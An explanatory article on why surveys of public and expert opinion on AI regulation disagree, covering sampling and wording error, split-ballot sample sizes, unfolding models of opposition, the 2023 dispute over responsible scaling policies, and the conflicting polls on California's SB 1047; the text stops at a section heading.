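# Measurement error in surveys of expert and public opinion on AI regulation

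## Why polls on AI regulation disagree

Surveys on AI regulation ask the public, or people who work in the field, whether and how far governments and companies should restrict AI. Legislators, campaigners and journalists cite the results as evidence of what people want, but the results often seem to conflict. On September 10, 2026, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported that 68% of likely voters would support a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, with 25% opposed (*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Eight days later, CBS News reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*).

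Polls that show majority support for developing AI slowly and for pausing it need not conflict, because the same person can agree with both. In a survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that has called for a pause, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until there is proof of safety. Those shares total well over 100%, so at least roughly a third of adults must have supported both. Results also look different when respondents have to choose between approaches. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most of 1,007 likely voters favored measures for the safe deployment of AI over an outright ban or no rules.

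Poll headlines can differ even when no one's opinion has changed. *Measurement error* occurs when the question, the answer options or the setting causes the recorded answer to differ from the respondent's view.

### The policies in the polls

A *ban* prohibits some kind of AI with no end date. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar's bill, the one in the 68% headline, would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill's definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

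A *pause* is a temporary halt to some kinds of AI development, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The same bill would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Licensing* means that a developer needs official permission before training or releasing certain systems. The bill would also require a form of licensing, with federal approval needed before advanced systems could be deployed.

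*Mandatory testing* requires developers to have their systems examined for dangers, usually before release. The requirement alone does not determine what happens to a system that fails. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports a survey in which voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favored a government-designed safety test and a new federal agency.

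A *scaling policy* is a commitment by the developer, not the state, to add safeguards or stop when the company's models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes that promise alongside similar ones from Meta and OpenAI, and complains that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

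A respondent can like some of a bill's policies and dislike others, but a poll about the whole bill records only one answer. A "no" is also hard to interpret, because a support-or-oppose question doesn't distinguish respondents who think the bill is reckless or otherwise bad from those who think it is too weak, even if better than nothing.

### Sampling error and measurement error

*Sampling error* is the difference between the answers from a sample and the answers the whole population would have given to the same question. It arises because chance decides who is in the sample. The margin of error describes its likely size. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in the Pew Research Center video *How precise are polls really?*, call this margin the "wiggle room" within which the true answer probably falls. For a simple random sample of $n$ people and a result near 50%, the usual 95% margin is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$,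 or 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people.

Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, had earlier called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). The margin of error covers only sampling error. A Pew explainer, republished as Brewminate's *Key things to know about election polls in the United States*, lists three other sources of error that matter as much: people who decline to answer, people the survey could never reach, and mismeasurement. In the method note to its own poll of about 1,000 registered voters on AI regulation, Fox News gives a sampling error of ±3 points. It adds that question wording and order can also influence results but doesn't estimate by how much.

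Comparing election polls with the vote count shows how far off their stated margin of error can be. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a 2016 study of 4,221 late-campaign polls, in which the historical margin was 6 or 7 points, while pollsters typically report 3. Polls on an AI pause can't be checked against a vote count, and question wording can probably affect their results more than it affects polls that ask which candidate someone plans to vote for.

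Errors can be random or systematic, whatever their origin. A random error pushes some answers up and others down: one person misreads the question, another clicks the wrong button. A systematic error pushes the whole result in one direction, as when a question mentions only the dangers of AI before asking about a ban. A simple model separates the parts:

answer = true view + wording effect + noise

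Averaging over $n$ respondents shrinks the random noise in their answers and the sampling error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The wording effect is present in everyone's answer, so its average stays the same however many people respond. Suppose a wording adds 8 points to support for a pause. With 1,000 respondents the typical total error, $\sqrt{8^2 + 1.6^2}$, is about 8.2 points, and with 16,000 it is still 8.0. The reported margin of error falls from 3.1 points to 0.8, so the poll looks four times as precise even though its total error has barely changed.

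Careless answers can pull a poll's results toward the middle instead of canceling out. If one respondent in ten picks "yes" or "no" at random, true support of 70% shows up as 68%, and true support of 2% shows up as nearly 7%. This error is systematic, so in the model it belongs with the wording effect. It distorts estimates of very small groups the most.

### What a "true view" can mean

The model assumes that each respondent has a view, which the question may distort. This assumption needs justification when most people have barely thought about the policy.

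Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly from one interview to the next, and researchers have disagreed about the reason ever since. One explanation is that people often have no opinion to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings that AI companies use in training, summarizes this position: people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even sophisticated people may lack stable opinions on questions they have not considered before. Experts in AI may therefore lack a settled view on licensing, for example. The other explanation, which *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) traces to work by Christopher Achen in 1975, attributes the inconsistency to measurement error, meaning that people have real attitudes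 but imprecise questions fail to capture them accurately.

If Achen is right that respondents have underlying attitudes, a researcher can get close to a respondent's attitude toward a policy by averaging their answers to several questions about it. But the average is no more meaningful than the single answers if the respondent never had an attitude.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, take a middle position between the two. They suppose that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads at that moment. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control but also does not want China to get ahead would say yes to a pause on some days and no on others. The considerations that happen to come to mind produce the noise in the model, and those that the question itself brings up produce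 the wording effect. That person's true view is the balance among all of these considerations, or roughly how often they would say yes if a pollster could ask them an even-handed question many times, each time as if for the first time.

A survey respondent can have a true view of a policy she has never heard of, but only as a tendency to favor or oppose it, not as a settled judgment. This tendency also differs from the opinion she would reach after a week of reading. A survey can measure either, but its designer has to choose which, because a question suited to one will be biased as a measure of the other.

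### The split-ballot experiment

Comparing published polls is a poor way to measure the effect of question wording. Four organizations asked Americans in 2026 whether AI is moving too fast. The share saying yes was 57% for Blue Rose Research (2026), 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 71% for YouGov (2026) and 64% in the poll covered by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) of the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

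Sampling error cannot explain a 14-point spread, especially since the Blue Rose survey had 6,594 respondents. Differences in the answer options may explain some of it. About 15% of respondents chose "not sure" in the Blue Rose and Pew surveys, whereas the three substantive answers that Ortutay and Sanders report account for 99% of responses in their poll. In that poll, 8% said that AI was moving too slowly, compared with 2% in each of the others. The surveys also ran in different months between February and October, and the organizations recruited respondents differently, which could have affected the results too.

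A *split-ballot experiment* separates the effect of wording from other explanations for a difference between poll results. The researcher writes two or more versions of a question, and a computer randomly assigns each respondent to one of them, within the same survey and at the same point in the questionnaire. Because assignment is random, the groups have the same average true view, apart from chance. Subtracting one group's result from the other's cancels out that view, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording.

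Chung, Trollip and colleagues (2022), in *Putting Things in Context*, ran an experiment of this kind for the polling firm HarrisX. One topic was the regulation of blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, which many respondents knew little about. Of the 1,212 adults who got the bare question, 28% supported regulation, 21% opposed it and 50% did not know. Of the 1,268 who got the question with a neutral description, 41% supported it, 21% opposed it and 38% did not know. The 95% margin on the 13-point rise in support is under 4 points, so the description clearly changed the answers. Opposition stayed the same, so the extra support seems to have come from people who would otherwise have said they did not know.

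The whole survey had 12,053 respondents and a sampling margin of ±0.9 points. A reader relying on that margin would have trusted a result of either 28% or 41% to within a point, depending on which version HarrisX used.

The experiment cannot show which of the two numbers is closer to the truth, because subtracting one from the other gives only the difference between the two wording effects, not the size of either. A reader who wants to know what the public currently thinks of blockchain regulation has reason to prefer 28%, reported with the 50% who did not know, while 41% may be better for judging how people react once they have heard what the policy is.

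Asking a question in several versions takes more interviews and more space in the survey, and researchers often don't do it. The AIMS survey, which tracks American attitudes to AI, included some reversed questions, such as swapping "support" for "oppose" in an item on slowing AI development. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) explains that concerns about survey length kept the team from varying the framings systematically.

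### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose that a change of wording shifts support by 5 points, from somewhere near 50%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift (the *power* of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the wording makes no difference. With $n$ people per version, each group's percentage has a variance of about $0.25/n$, and the difference between two independent groups has the sum of their variances, $0.5/n$. To pass the test, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For it to pass four times out of five, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. Solving for $n$ gives

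$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people per version, or about 3,140 in all.

Most surveys need more respondents than a simple random sample would, because pollsters weight their data. They count some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, which makes estimates less stable. The *design effect* is the factor by which the sample must grow to make up for this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults and had a design effect of 1.68, so it carried about as much information as a simple random sample of 790. Researchers can avoid this loss of precision by comparing the versions without weights, but the result then describes the people in the sample and not the country.

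| Difference to detect | People per version, simple random sample | People per version, design effect of 1.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,360 | 7,330 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,640 |
| 8 points | 610 | 1,030 |
| 10 points | 390 | 660 |

Polls on AI policy commonly have about 1,000 respondents. *Trump and AI* (2026), with 1,007 likely voters and a stated margin of error of 4.0 points, is typical. If 1,000 people are split evenly between two wordings, the chance of detecting a real 5-point effect is about 35%, even before weighting. The chance reaches 80% only when the effect is about 9 points. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a poll is therefore weak evidence that the wording didn't matter. Also, with 500 people per wording, only a gap of more than 6 points is statistically significant, so a true 5-point effect will look larger than it is whenever it is detected. The AI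 Policy Institute was right to check whether its respondents' preferences changed with the wording, but if each wording went to half of its 1,007 voters, the check could easily have missed a 5-point shift.

Academic samples are often smaller still. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson et al., 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found a median of 607 participants. If a sample of that size is split in half, a comparison between the halves has 80% power only for differences of 11 percentage points or more.

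Differences between subgroups require the largest samples. To detect that a wording shifts Republicans' answers 5 points more than Democrats', with equal numbers of each, a researcher needs more than 12,000 people, four times the sample for a simple 5-point effect. Testing more wordings also leaves fewer people for each one. With four wordings and 250 people on each, a comparison between any two has 80% power only if they differ by at least 12 or 13 points. A pollster who can afford 1,000 interviews therefore does better to test two sharply different wordings than four similar ones.

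## What opposition to a policy can mean

Two people who tell a pollster they oppose a licensing law for AI may want opposite things. One might want the government to leave developers alone, while the other wants a ban and thinks licenses would only make the technology look safe.

To tell such answers apart, it helps to compare three policies: the status quo $Q$, the proposal $P$ in the question, and a stricter alternative $R$ that a respondent may have in mind even if it isn't mentioned. In a poll on AI, $Q$ might be the present rules, $P$ mandatory testing before release, and $R$ a ban on superintelligence.

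### Four positions on a proposal

A respondent can hold any of four positions on $P$:

- *No new rules*: she likes $Q$ best and thinks $P$ restricts too much.
- *About right*: she likes $P$ best.
- *Insufficient but good*: she wants $R$ but would rather have $P$ than $Q$.
- *Counterproductive*: she wants $R$ and thinks $P$ is worse than $Q$, because it gives false comfort or gets in the way of $R$.

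People who want no new rules and people who find $P$ counterproductive both think it is worse than the status quo, but a legislator would have to amend it in opposite directions to win over each group. People who think $P$ is better than the status quo but insufficient would vote for it over the status quo in a referendum, but some of them will tell a pollster that they oppose it, depending on how they interpret the question.

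### Two readings of "Do you support it?"

Political scientists often describe preferences like these with a *spatial model*. Policies lie on a line, here running from 0 (no rules, the status quo in this example) to 10 (a full ban). Each person has an *ideal point*, the level of strictness she likes best, and prefers whichever of two policies is nearer to it. With $Q$ at 0 and $P$ at 4, everyone whose ideal point is above 2 prefers $P$.

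Suppose 100 people answer a poll, of whom 20 have an ideal point of 0, 45 have one of 4, and 35 have one of 10. The pollster asks, "Do you support $P$?" Respondents may take this to mean "Is $P$ better than $Q$?" On this comparison reading, everyone except the 20 says yes, and support is 80%. They may also take it to mean "Is $P$ about what you want?" On this match reading, only the 45 say yes, and support is 45%. The two results differ by 35 points even though respondents' views of the policy are the same in both cases.

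Real respondents will probably differ in how they read the question. If a share $s$ of the 35 people who want a ban compare $P$ with the status quo, and the rest look for a match, support is $45 + 35s$ percent. If they split evenly, the poll reports 62.5%, which isn't the correct figure for either reading.

Who counts as an opponent also depends on the reading. On the comparison reading there are 20 opponents, all of whom want no new rules. On the match reading there are 55, of whom 35 (64%) want something stricter. A headline saying that most people oppose mandatory testing would report the answers accurately but lead most readers to the wrong conclusion.

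| Position | Ranking | Is $P$ better than $Q$? | Is $P$ about what you want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | $Q$ first | No | No |
| About right | $P$ first | Yes | Yes |
| Insufficient but good | $R$, then $P$, then $Q$ | Yes | No |
| Counterproductive | $R$, then $Q$, then $P$ | No | No |

A pollster who asks both questions directly can identify the people who think $P$ is good but insufficient, because only they answer yes to the first and no to the second. The two groups who think $P$ is bad give the same answers. To tell them apart, the pollster also needs to ask whether $P$ goes too far.

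### Why "counterproductive" does not fit on the line

The spatial model cannot represent someone who wants $R$ but ranks $P$ below $Q$. Because $P$ lies between $Q$ and $R$, anyone whose ideal point is at or above $P$ is nearer to $P$ than to $Q$, and anyone whose ideal point is at or below $P$ is nearer to $P$ than to $R$. So nobody can rank $P$ last.

People hold the position anyway, because they judge what adopting $P$ would lead to and not only how strict it is. Take one of the 35 people with an ideal point of 10, and suppose that her dissatisfaction with a policy equals its distance from that point: 10 for $Q$, 6 for $P$ and 0 for $R$. She believes that passing $P$ would end all hope of $R$, and that if the legislature rejects $P$, it will adopt $R$ with probability $r$. Rejection then leaves her with an expected dissatisfaction of $10(1-r)$, against a certain 6 if $P$ passes. She should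 want $P$ to fail only if

$$10(1-r) < 6, \quad \text{that is, } r > 40\%.$$

If she puts the chance of a ban at 10%, she should take $P$, even though she is sure $P$ rules out what she really wants. The threshold depends on how quickly dissatisfaction grows with distance. If it grows with the square of the distance, a common assumption in spatial models, the threshold rises to 64%.

Two people can therefore want the same ban and disagree about $P$ only because their political forecasts differ. A pollster would be wrong to interpret their "yes" and "no" as a difference in how much regulation they want.

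By contrast, someone worried about false comfort may expect companies with a safety certificate to take more risks than they would without one. On a scale of how cautious developers actually are, she would place $P$ below $Q$, regardless of where the pollster places it. Her ranking then fits the spatial model, but with the policies in a different order from the one the pollster assumed.

Suppose that 10 of the 35 people who want a ban find $P$ counterproductive, for either reason. Even if everyone compares $P$ with the status quo, support falls from 80% to 70%, and a third of the 30 opponents now want a ban. Stating the comparison in the question would remove the ambiguity, but the opponents would still include both people who want a ban and people who want no rules at all.

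### Disagreement from above and from below

Psychologists ran into a similar problem when they began to measure attitudes. In the 1920s, Louis Thurstone placed statements along a scale from one extreme to the other and asked people which they agreed with. He expected people to endorse statements near their own position and reject those too far away on either side. *The application of an unfolding model of the PIRT type* (1988) later used Thurstone's theory of how people compare one thing with another to derive a single-peaked pattern of this kind, in which agreement is most likely near the person's own position.

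Clyde Coombs named the approach *unfolding* in 1950. The strictness line is like a strip of paper folded at a person's ideal point so that both ends point the same way. For someone at 6, $P$ is 2 units from the fold, $R$ is 4 and $Q$ is 6, so she prefers $P$ to $R$ and $R$ to $Q$. A researcher sees only this folded order and has to unfold many people's rankings to recover the line.

In *The Graded Unfolding Model*, Roberts and Laughlin (1996) extended the idea to answers that express a degree of agreement, such as "strongly agree" or "disagree." They noted that researchers sometimes analyzed these answers with cumulative models, which assume that agreement keeps rising along the scale, although then-recent work suggested that unfolding models were more appropriate.

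Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, explain the generalized version of this model with a statement about immigration: "I am fine with the current level of enforcement." Moderates agree. Conservatives disagree because they want more enforcement, and liberals disagree because they want less. The model therefore assumes four hidden answers: disagreeing from below, agreeing from below, agreeing from above and disagreeing from above. The survey records only two, so each recorded answer is a sum:

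$$\Pr(\text{disagree}) = \Pr(\text{disagree from below}) + \Pr(\text{disagree from above}).$$

People can oppose mandatory AI testing because they want something weaker or because they want something stricter. Disagreement with a statement in favor of a total ban is easier to interpret, since nobody can want anything stricter. The ambiguity is greatest for policies in the middle of the scale of strictness, such as licensing, testing and scaling policies.

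Duck-Mayr and Montgomery also explain that the fold should disappear when people choose between exactly two policies and prefer the nearer one, which is the comparison reading. Support for the stricter policy can then only rise as a person's ideal point moves up the scale. A legislator deciding between a bill and the status quo should behave this way, so standard methods for estimating ideology from votes assume that two legislators who vote together have similar motives.

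Legislators at the ideological extremes sometimes refuse to support a bill that moves policy in their direction because it is still too far from what they want. *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) gives the example of House Resolution 6, which every Republican and three Democrats voted against. Two of the three Democrats were Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, whom observers often place at their party's extreme.

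Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, build this behavior into a model with three positions that match $Q$, $P$ and $R$: the status quo, the proposal, and a more extreme policy that some legislators would like better. A member votes yes only if $P$ beats both of the others. In one version of the model, a member with ideal point $x$ does so with probability

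$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{-(x-P)^2}}{e^{-(x-Q)^2} + e^{-(x-P)^2} + e^{-(x-R)^2}}.$$

Each term grows as the policy gets closer to $x$. Suppose $Q$ is at 0, $P$ at 4 and $R$ at 10. A respondent with an ideal point of 4 will almost certainly say yes. The probability of a yes drops to about 50% at 2, where $P$ ties with $Q$, and at 7, where $P$ ties with $R$. If $R$ moves very far away, its term vanishes and the model reduces to comparing $P$ with the status quo, $Q$.

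On this account, a respondent who has no stricter policy in mind will compare $P$ with $Q$, while one who has just heard about a ban may compare $P$ with the ban. News of a bill to ban superintelligence could then lower measured support for mandatory testing without changing how strict anyone wants the rules to be. This prediction is based on a model of legislators, who have reasons for a protest vote that survey respondents lack, so it needs to be tested on survey respondents.

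The evidence for Congress is fairly strong. Lei and Rodriguez's model described House votes from 1987 to 2022 better than the standard method did, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, and gave more plausible positions for the most extreme members. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery also found that unfolding improved on standard methods for survey answers, Supreme Court votes and a recent Congress.

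### When researchers score agreement as strictness

Researchers often add up a respondent's answers to several questions and treat the total as a measure of how much regulation she wants. This works if everyone compares each policy with the status quo, but not if people agree only with policies close to what they want.

Suppose a survey asks about incident reporting (strictness 2), mandatory testing (4) and a ban (10), and people agree with any policy within 3 points of their ideal point.

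| Ideal point | Policies she agrees with | Number of agreements | Average strictness of those policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reporting | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Reporting, testing | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | Ban | 1 | 10 |

Counting how many policies each person endorses gives the same score to someone who wants no rules and someone who wants a ban, and it makes a moderate look like the strictest of the three. Averaging the strictness of the policies each person endorses, which is close to how Thurstone scored responses, puts the three in the right order.

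The way respondents interpret the question can even change the sign of a correlation. In the poll of 100 people, the correlation between a person's ideal point and a "yes" to $P$ is +0.71 if everyone compares $P$ with the status quo, but −0.31 if everyone checks whether $P$ matches their ideal point. An analyst with the second set of answers might report that people who worry most about AI are less supportive of regulating it, when many of them said no because they wanted more regulation.

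Unfolding models can correct some of this, but they need answers to several questions. If someone rejects mandatory testing but supports a ban, the second answer shows that they consider testing too weak. A poll that asks only about testing can't distinguish this objection from the view that testing is too strict, so unfolding models can't correct its result.

The standard unfolding model also has flaws. Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, point out that it treats disagreement as symmetric, so that a person 3 points above a policy is as likely to reject it as a person 3 points below. But opponents of AI regulation may well be more likely to reject a testing law than people who want a ban are. The model also assumes that people at both extremes always disagree with a statement. If the statement is reversed to "The government should not require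 testing," both groups should agree with it, and the reversal alone can change the model's estimates of where people stand. Lei and Rodriguez propose an alternative that avoids both problems by allowing asymmetry and inferring each item's direction from the data.

People who think a policy is good but insufficient and people who think it is counterproductive may both want the same ban, so a method that estimates only ideal points cannot distinguish them. The two groups disagree about whether $P$ is better than $Q$, and researchers have to ask respondents about that directly.

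### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

In the fall of 2023, people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI publicly debated company scaling policies. Most stated both what they ideally wanted and what they thought of the proposal, so we can compare the two.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the proposal, and Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, thought widespread adoption of good RSPs would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with business as usual, but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Here $Q$ is companies scaling up without such commitments, $P$ is RSPs, and $R$ is a halt to frontier development, or regulation strict enough to force one.

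Karnofsky (2023), *We're Not Ready*, is the clearest example of the view that a policy can be good but insufficient. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. He still called scaling policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who saw less danger, but insisted that regulation would have to follow and should almost certainly be stricter. He argued that people should not fight improvements on the status quo just because others might mistake them for sufficient progress.

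Karnofsky's support for a pause on AI development depended on how it would be enacted and enforced. He thought a US moratorium on training runs above a computing threshold would probably be good if Congress legislated it with broad public support. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it and enforcement was spotty. He could therefore have answered yes or no to a poll asking whether he supported "a pause on AI development". He also worried that people might mistake his lack of active advocacy for opposition to outcomes he supported.

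Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop the idea, held a similar view. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he judged that pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world, and that very good scaling policies could perhaps cut the risk tenfold. He believed these policies would make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have "significant reservations" if he thought the opposite. He did not regard them as a substitute for regulation.

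Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, called scaling policies a necessary first step and wanted governments to impose stronger, mandatory versions. He told pause advocates to write their own conditions for resuming development into such policies. He argued that if those conditions were impossible to meet, the policy would amount to a full stop. On his account, "responsible scaling policy" can describe anything from a mild commitment to something as strict as $R$, so the term does not name a point on the strictness line.

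The critics mostly wanted $R$ too. Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, wrote that in a saner world all progress toward artificial general intelligence would already have stopped, and accused companies of using scaling policies to "safety-wash" their work. They did not explicitly say that the policies were worse than nothing, but they described them as an obstacle to a halt. Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, was more explicit, expecting the framework to be "negative by default." He argued that because the policies set no numerical limits on risk, policymakers would struggle to tell a strong version from a weak one and would probably write the weak one into law, with little time left to correct it. He would have welcomed an extremely ambitious version.

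In response to Karnofsky's complaint about fighting improvements, some readers said the policies would not be improvements if people thought they were enough. One added that the policies might use up a limited period of political will on something weaker. These critics and Karnofsky therefore disagreed about whether $P$ would make $R$ less likely. In the spatial example, that forecast separates "insufficient but good" from "counterproductive".

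The verdict of Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, depended on that forecast. He considered Anthropic's policy a strong first step if the company gave it a less reassuring name and said clearly that much more was needed. He thought scaling policies were good alongside efforts to get stronger measures, but not as a substitute for them. He would have had to guess what other people were going to do before he could answer a form that offered only "support" and "oppose."

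If a pollster had asked them in October 2023 whether they supported responsible scaling policies, Karnofsky, Christiano and Hubinger would presumably have said yes, and Leahy, Alfour and Campos no. It would have been wrong to infer from these answers that any of the supporters was satisfied with the policies or that any of the critics opposed regulation.

A similar misunderstanding arose without a poll. Leahy and Alfour complained that because so many people publicly endorsed scaling policies, outsiders kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a halt. The supporters were saying that $P$ was better than $Q$, but their audience took them to mean that $P$ was what they wanted. Leahy and Alfour called such endorsements lying. A reader replied that a person can honestly campaign for a $15 minimum wage while preferring $20, as long as she does not hide her preference.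 The reply is convincing about honesty, but a listener who hears only about the $15 still won't know that she prefers $20.

### How the positions have changed since

By 2025 the argument had shifted from company policies to superintelligence. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divided the community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely, who tend to favor voluntary commitments, and people who do not want to race, who tend to favor binding standards. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. None of the chief executives of the leading US AI companies signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, though Tegmark invited them all to do so.

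Several people replied that they fitted neither camp. One wanted to work toward global coordination but thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. An OpenAI researcher agreed that AI needed thoughtful regulation but would not sign, because superintelligence has no agreed definition and a prohibition might drive development into secrecy. Another person would happily have signed the first part of the statement but objected to making such a decision by polls or a vote. A refusal to sign could therefore reflect an objection to the drafting or to one clause, and a scale of strictness cannot measure either.

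Some forecasts have also changed. One participant in the 2023 debate estimated that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, but withdrew the estimate in a note added in March 2026. The fear that company promises would crowd out stricter laws also seems somewhat less justified now, since Sen. Sanders's office cites those promises, and the companies' failure to keep them, to argue for a ban. But Congress has not passed the bill, and nobody can observe how it would have fared if the companies had promised nothing.

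Responsible scaling policies have changed since people first argued about them. Anthropic's had reached version 3.1 by the time of *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, an essay critical of the company. If a survey had asked the same question about "responsible scaling policies" in 2023 and 2026, a change in the result could reflect new opinions, new forecasts about regulation, or differences between the policies respondents were judging.

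## Describing the policy: background, arguments and endorsers

A pollster asking about a policy that few respondents know has to decide how much to tell them. She can just name the policy, add a description of what it would do, or also give arguments for and against it, sometimes with the names of people on each side. The choice matters most for bills, because most people learn nothing about a bill from its number, whereas they can partly understand a policy like "a six-month pause on AI development" from its name.

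### What each format measures

A question that names a policy without describing it, like the one in the blockchain experiment, records people's existing opinions, or that they have none. But people who answer have to fill in the details themselves, so two supporters of the same bill may be imagining different laws. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, majorities claimed at least a basic understanding of AI and few claimed advanced knowledge. Presumably fewer people know about any particular bill.

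A description gives everyone the same policy to judge, but the pollster has to choose which facts to include, and that choice can change the result a lot even if every fact is true. In *Our research shows how word choice can have a huge impact*, Greenberg and Harris (2022) asked 1,350 mostly conservative Americans whether the country spends too little on defense. Each respondent first read either nothing or one of seven true facts. Among those who read what share of all US spending goes to the military, 62% said "too little." Among those who read its share of discretionary spending, a smaller total that makes the military's part look bigger, 26.5% did. Greenberg and Harris picked these two groups because they were the most extreme of the eight, which probably exaggerates the gap. Still, when they pooled the facts that made spending look large and compared them with those that made it look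 small, the difference was much larger than chance would explain.

Including arguments for and against a policy in the question brings measured opinion closer to what people would think after a public debate. People who have heard both sides are also harder to sway with one well-chosen fact. But the pollster still decides which arguments to include, how persuasively to word them and which side goes last. The two sides rarely get equal time in a real campaign, so answers to a balanced question may differ from public opinion after one.

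When a survey question names the endorsers of an AI safety bill, respondents who can't evaluate the bill can still judge it by whether they trust those endorsers. Their answers then depend on the list of endorsers as well as on the bill.

### The polls on California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to make plans for preventing disasters. If a model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the state attorney general could have sued a developer that had ignored its own plan or fallen short of industry best practice. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In the meantime, both sides cited polls as evidence that the public agreed with them.

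The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates for regulation, surveyed 1,000 Californians in July for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and found 59% support for SB 1047 and 20% opposition. In August the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which found 28% support and 46% opposition. AIPI then wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. Their poll, which AIPI released as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, found 62% support and 25% opposition.

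Two of the bill's co-sponsors also commissioned polls, which described the bill without giving arguments. The results appear in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). YouGov interviewed voters nationwide for the second poll.

| Poll (2024) | Respondents | What they read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
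| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely voters, California | Description | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | Description, both sides' arguments | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely voters, California | Description, opponents' argument | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 registered voters, US | Description | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | 1,018 likely voters, California | Description, both sides' arguments | 62% | 25% |

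Support was 34 points higher in the joint poll than in the Chamber's. The margin of error on that difference is under 5 points, so sampling error can account for little of it. The questions themselves differ in almost every clause:

| | AIPI, July | Rosenblatt, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
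| Duties | Safety tests | "orders from state bureaucrats" | Safety protocols, audits, certification |
| Penalty | Liability for catastrophic harm after inadequate precautions | Potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines | Civil suits by the attorney general |
| New state body | None mentioned | An agency to determine how companies can develop AI | A board to regulate large models |
| Case for the bill | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
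| Case against the bill | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving with investment and jobs | Concentration of power in the industry, harm to open-source AI |
| Side heard last | Opponents | Opponents | Supporters |

Bold Decision's question told respondents what the bill might cost but not its purpose, and did not include the words "safety" or "risk". Its reference to small startups was also misleading, given the bill's $100 million threshold. The magazine The American Prospect reported that no known model was estimated to have cost that much to train. A Chamber representative told the magazine that the question came directly from language in the bill. Brookings (2024) listed several points that people had misrepresented, including the range of developers the bill covered.

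AIPI's main question in July also did not mention that the bill, at that time, would have created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. When AIPI asked about eight parts of the bill one by one, this was the least popular, with 53% support, compared with 74% for requiring safety measures.

### The question before the question

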